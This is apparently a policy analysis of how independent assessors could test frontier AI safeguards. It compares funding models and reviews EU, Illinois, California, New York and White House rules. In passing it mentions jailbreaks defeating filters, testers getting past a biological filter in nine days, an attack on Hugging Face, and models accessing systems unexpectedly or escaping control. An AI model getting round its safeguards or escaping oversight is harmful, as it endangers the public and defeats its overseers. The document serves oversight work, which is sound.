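A pooled fund would take the choice of assessor away from AI companies. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that leading AI companies each contribute about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. It estimates this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large public companies pay their financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, decide who qualifies as an assessor, and select and pay the assessors.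 Assessors would rotate after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

Koivula and Tlaie cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. If companies instead paid into a pooled fund, no single company could punish an assessor for a harsh report. The companies together could still punish the fund by contributing less, so a compulsory levy would be safer than voluntary payments. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum convene the fund's founders and provide the initial funding, which would give the companies under assessment early influence over the fund. Assessors would also depend on one source of income, and a group that fell out with the fund's managers might struggle to find other work.

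A public inspectorate doesn't need the goodwill of the companies it inspects, and a government can act on what its inspectors find. Charnock and colleagues point out that on-site inspection is already common in meat production, drug manufacturing, food hygiene, nuclear power and banking. The main weakness of a public inspectorate is skill. Brundage and colleagues favor private auditors partly because they don't want to rely entirely on governments to have the expertise, capacity and agility for this work.

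Government reviews can also be secretive. In September 2026, a coalition of advocates asked President Trump to publish a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable AI systems. The framework supports an executive order he issued in June. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) describes a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access. If outsiders don't know what the reviewers check, they can't tell what it means when a model passes.

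Insurers have a direct financial reason to want accurate assessments, and they have organized safety inspections before. Koivula and Tlaie describe how a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the inspection organizations now known as TÜV. Insurers could charge an AI developer less if outside assessors had tested its safeguards.

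Boilers were easier to insure because explosions were local and common enough for insurers to learn from past claims. An AI catastrophe could be global and unprecedented. An insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million also has no financial reason to care whether an accident would cost $1 billion or $100 billion. Developers have little reason to insure against harm to strangers unless the law makes them pay for that harm, so Koivula and Tlaie also want clear liability laws. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies.

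Large customers can also demand assessments, and governments are among the largest. Brundage and colleagues recommend audit requirements in public procurement, with the strictest ones for uses such as health and defense. However, customers mostly care about risks to themselves. A hospital needs to know whether a model gives its doctors the right doses, but it has much less reason to pay for a test of whether a stranger could use the model to make a pathogen.

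### Too few assessors, and no settled standards

A pooled fund on the scale that Koivula and Tlaie propose would probably have enough money. Even one company's $10 million would cover the computing bill for METR's Hugging Face investigation 25 times over. Qualified people are harder to find, and changing who pays them doesn't increase their number.

Strict independence rules make the shortage worse. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, proposes a compromise for the experts whom the European Commission appoints. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The proposal would ban current ties to any provider of general-purpose models. Until August 2028, the Commission could appoint people who had just left a provider. After that, it could not appoint anyone who had a conflict of interest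 with any provider in the previous 12 months.

This would quickly bring in people who know where safeguards fail, although some would be judging former colleagues. The ban on current ties might have a larger effect. Uuk counts arrangements for computing access as ties, so the ban could exclude METR as long as it accepts free use of companies' models.

Licensing assessors before standards exist would create a different problem. If a law required every assessor to have a license by next year, the licensing body would need a way to recognize good safeguard testing, and experts don't yet agree on one. It would probably judge applicants by things that are easy to check, such as years in business and written procedures. A large accounting firm would qualify, while a new six-person group expert at breaking AI filters might not. The public would reasonably assume that the licensed firm was more skilled.

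If the license also required today's methods, an assessor with a better idea would need permission to try it.

It would be better for licensing to start with rules of conduct and add skill requirements later. Rules about conflicts of interest, data security and disclosure of access don't depend on the science of assessment, which is still immature. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program with tiers and specialty endorsements, so skill requirements could come one at a time. A firm could qualify to audit a company's procedures without qualifying to red-team its biological safeguards. Red teamers could qualify by finding a planted weakness.

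None of the five designs handles access, independence, skill and enforcement well by itself, but they can be combined. A law could guarantee access, a fund supported by a compulsory levy could assign and pay the assessors, and private or nonprofit teams could do the testing. A public body would oversee the teams and decide what to do about their findings. This combination would need legislation, so assessments will have to rely on voluntary contracts until then. Those contracts will also give most assessors the experience that a later license would require.

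### What current rules cover

The table summarizes the main European and American rules as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Does it cover whether safeguards work? | Access | Independence | Who checks the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes, including under attack | Adequate access, information and time, including model internals where appropriate | Evaluators must be independent and external, and the company selects them | The EU's AI Office receives a description of the access and resources they had |
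| European Commission evaluations | They can, when investigating serious risks | Up to the level of the provider's own employees | The Commission weighs ownership, staff and contracts, and experts declare their interests | The Commission, which can dismiss them |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Mostly no, since it covers compliance with the developer's own framework and other duties | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | No financial interest in each other, and no pay that depends on results | The audit provisions name nobody |
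| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No audit required | None | None | No required auditor to check |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Yes, for the company's internal controls | No rule among the dated commitments | The auditor must be external, with no further rule among the dated commitments | The dated commitments name nobody |

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and these companies can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code's safety chapter lists four risks that companies must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

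Appendix 3.5 requires companies that sign the Code to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to the companies' own tests. These evaluations must follow the rest of Appendix 3, which covers the effectiveness of safeguards. Evaluators should consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely they are to weaken. The more a company relies on a safeguard to call a risk acceptable, the more thorough the testing must be. Checking only that the company followed its own plan is therefore not enough under the Code.

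One of two exceptions lets a company go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint anyone qualified. The company must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is sensible given the shortage of qualified evaluators, but the company runs the search and judges the applicants, so it could avoid outside evaluation by searching halfheartedly.

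The other exception is for a model that is about as safe as an earlier reference model, or safer. Among other conditions, the new model must score at most negligibly higher on capability tests and have no known change in its safeguards that would materially increase the risk. This works well for a minor update but less well when attackers improve, because a new jailbreak that defeats both models doesn't change how they compare. The jailbreak might show that the older model is no longer safe enough to serve as a reference, but the company would then have up to six months to find another reference or do the full assessment.

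After a model's release, the Code also requires companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the same exception for similar models applies. Companies can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions on responsible testing and disclosure. They also can't delay publication of findings for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. That deadline would be a useful addition to the voluntary contracts that American companies have signed.

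The appendix lists three qualifications for evaluators: expertise, information security and agreement to protect commercial secrets. But it doesn't set up a body to accredit them. The company must tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, what access and resources its evaluators had. It must also supply at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office could see from this that an evaluator had only three days to work, but would find it harder to tell whether the evaluator was competent.

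### The Commission's own evaluations

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, gain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model when it lacks the information to judge whether the provider is complying with the Act. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate serious risks across the EU, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. This second kind of evaluation could examine whether safeguards work, whatever the company has promised in its own policy. Neither kind is routine, so Article 92 doesn't guarantee regular assessment.

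Detailed rules entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to request source code, model weights, access to the infrastructure hosting the model, and any access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. This would solve a problem voluntary assessors face when they run private tests on a company's equipment.

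The Commission can appoint outside experts from a list it builds through public calls or directly from the scientific panel. When judging their independence, it considers shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. Uuk criticized the draft for only requiring the Commission to consider these factors. By comparison, the EU's medicines agency bars experts who have worked in the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. The final version added a requirement that experts declare their interests, which Uuk had asked for, but its rules on experts still don't stop them from joining an AI company afterward.

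Providers can object to an expert, but the Commission can dismiss the expert on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. This makes it difficult for a company to remove a tough evaluator by raising doubts.

The Commission can also keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider broke the law. In the EU, an evaluator's finding could therefore lead a public authority to stop a release, even though the evaluator has no veto.

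The public may learn little about these evaluations, because the regulation's chapter on them doesn't require published summaries. Uuk asked for a summary of each evaluation to be published, with trade secrets removed.

### Illinois, California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, effective January 1, 2027, require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Illinois used the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says advocates also pushed for mandatory audits in California and New York, but neither final law included them. In those states, no outsider has to check that a developer's framework is adequate or that the developer follows it.

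Starting in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require annual audits of developers of the largest models if the developer and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million. An outside auditor must report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, which includes duties to publish a framework, follow it, and manage the risks of using models internally. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls.

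This audit mostly checks whether the developer kept its promises. Suppose the imaginary chatbot company's framework requires its biological filter to block 95% of a fixed set of test requests. The filter blocks 98%, so the company has complied, even though two biology graduates got past it in nine days. If the company had promised a month of red teaming before each release, the auditor would have to check that it took place. Developers therefore have an incentive to promise little. They can also weaken a framework later if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

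Another part of the same section might give auditors more to check. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If the developer publicly says that its filter stops novices from making pathogens, an auditor could ask whether the evidence supports that. The law doesn't specify how far auditors should go in checking such statements.

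The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The harm must come from a single incident and exceed the casualty or damage thresholds used in California and New York. Cyberattacks count only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or, apparently, has escaped someone's control. An attack in which a criminal directs the model seems to fall outside the definition, although many safeguards exist to prevent such attacks.

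The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The text doesn't expressly mention interviews or tests of live systems. To protect secrets, the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the results. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and could hire a different one after a harsh report. The auditor must be competent and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which barely exist for AI safeguards. The audit provisions don't require auditors to have a license and assign no agency to check their work, though the report must disclose the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest.

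The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It makes the redactions itself, but must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can. By default, the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive only the redacted copy.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. For a company just large enough to need an audit, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A critical public report may worry such a company more than the fine. The delay until 2028 leaves some time to train auditors and write the missing standards.

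### The White House Accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord have much earlier deadlines. According to Stan, each has agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review its compliance. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

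The companies therefore have to hire auditors up to a month before they have to set the standards that the auditors will presumably check. An auditor that starts early could point out weak standards before the company adopts them, but might then be auditing its own advice. The company could also choose a lenient auditor and write easy standards.

Mascellino reported in September that under the Accord, the auditor should assess whether a company's controls work, which in principle goes further than the Illinois audit. But the controls in the latest announcement concern the models' own behavior. The White House said they should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Such controls would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but not a person asking a chatbot for help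 with a pathogen.

The commitments with deadlines don't specify who may serve as auditor, what access the auditor gets, or what the auditor must publish. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm that already sells it other services. OpenAI has already presented its embedded pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, so the deadline may change little for the company.

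Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance, and would probably benefit from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited. The question is still a good one, and the companies don't answer it in their commitments.

The White House is considering giving the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. That could affect the Illinois audits, because the state's law lets developers follow a federal rule instead if it meets certain conditions. One condition is that the federal rule requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A binding Accord that only required companies to hire an auditor, with no rules on access or conflicts of interest, would probably not qualify.
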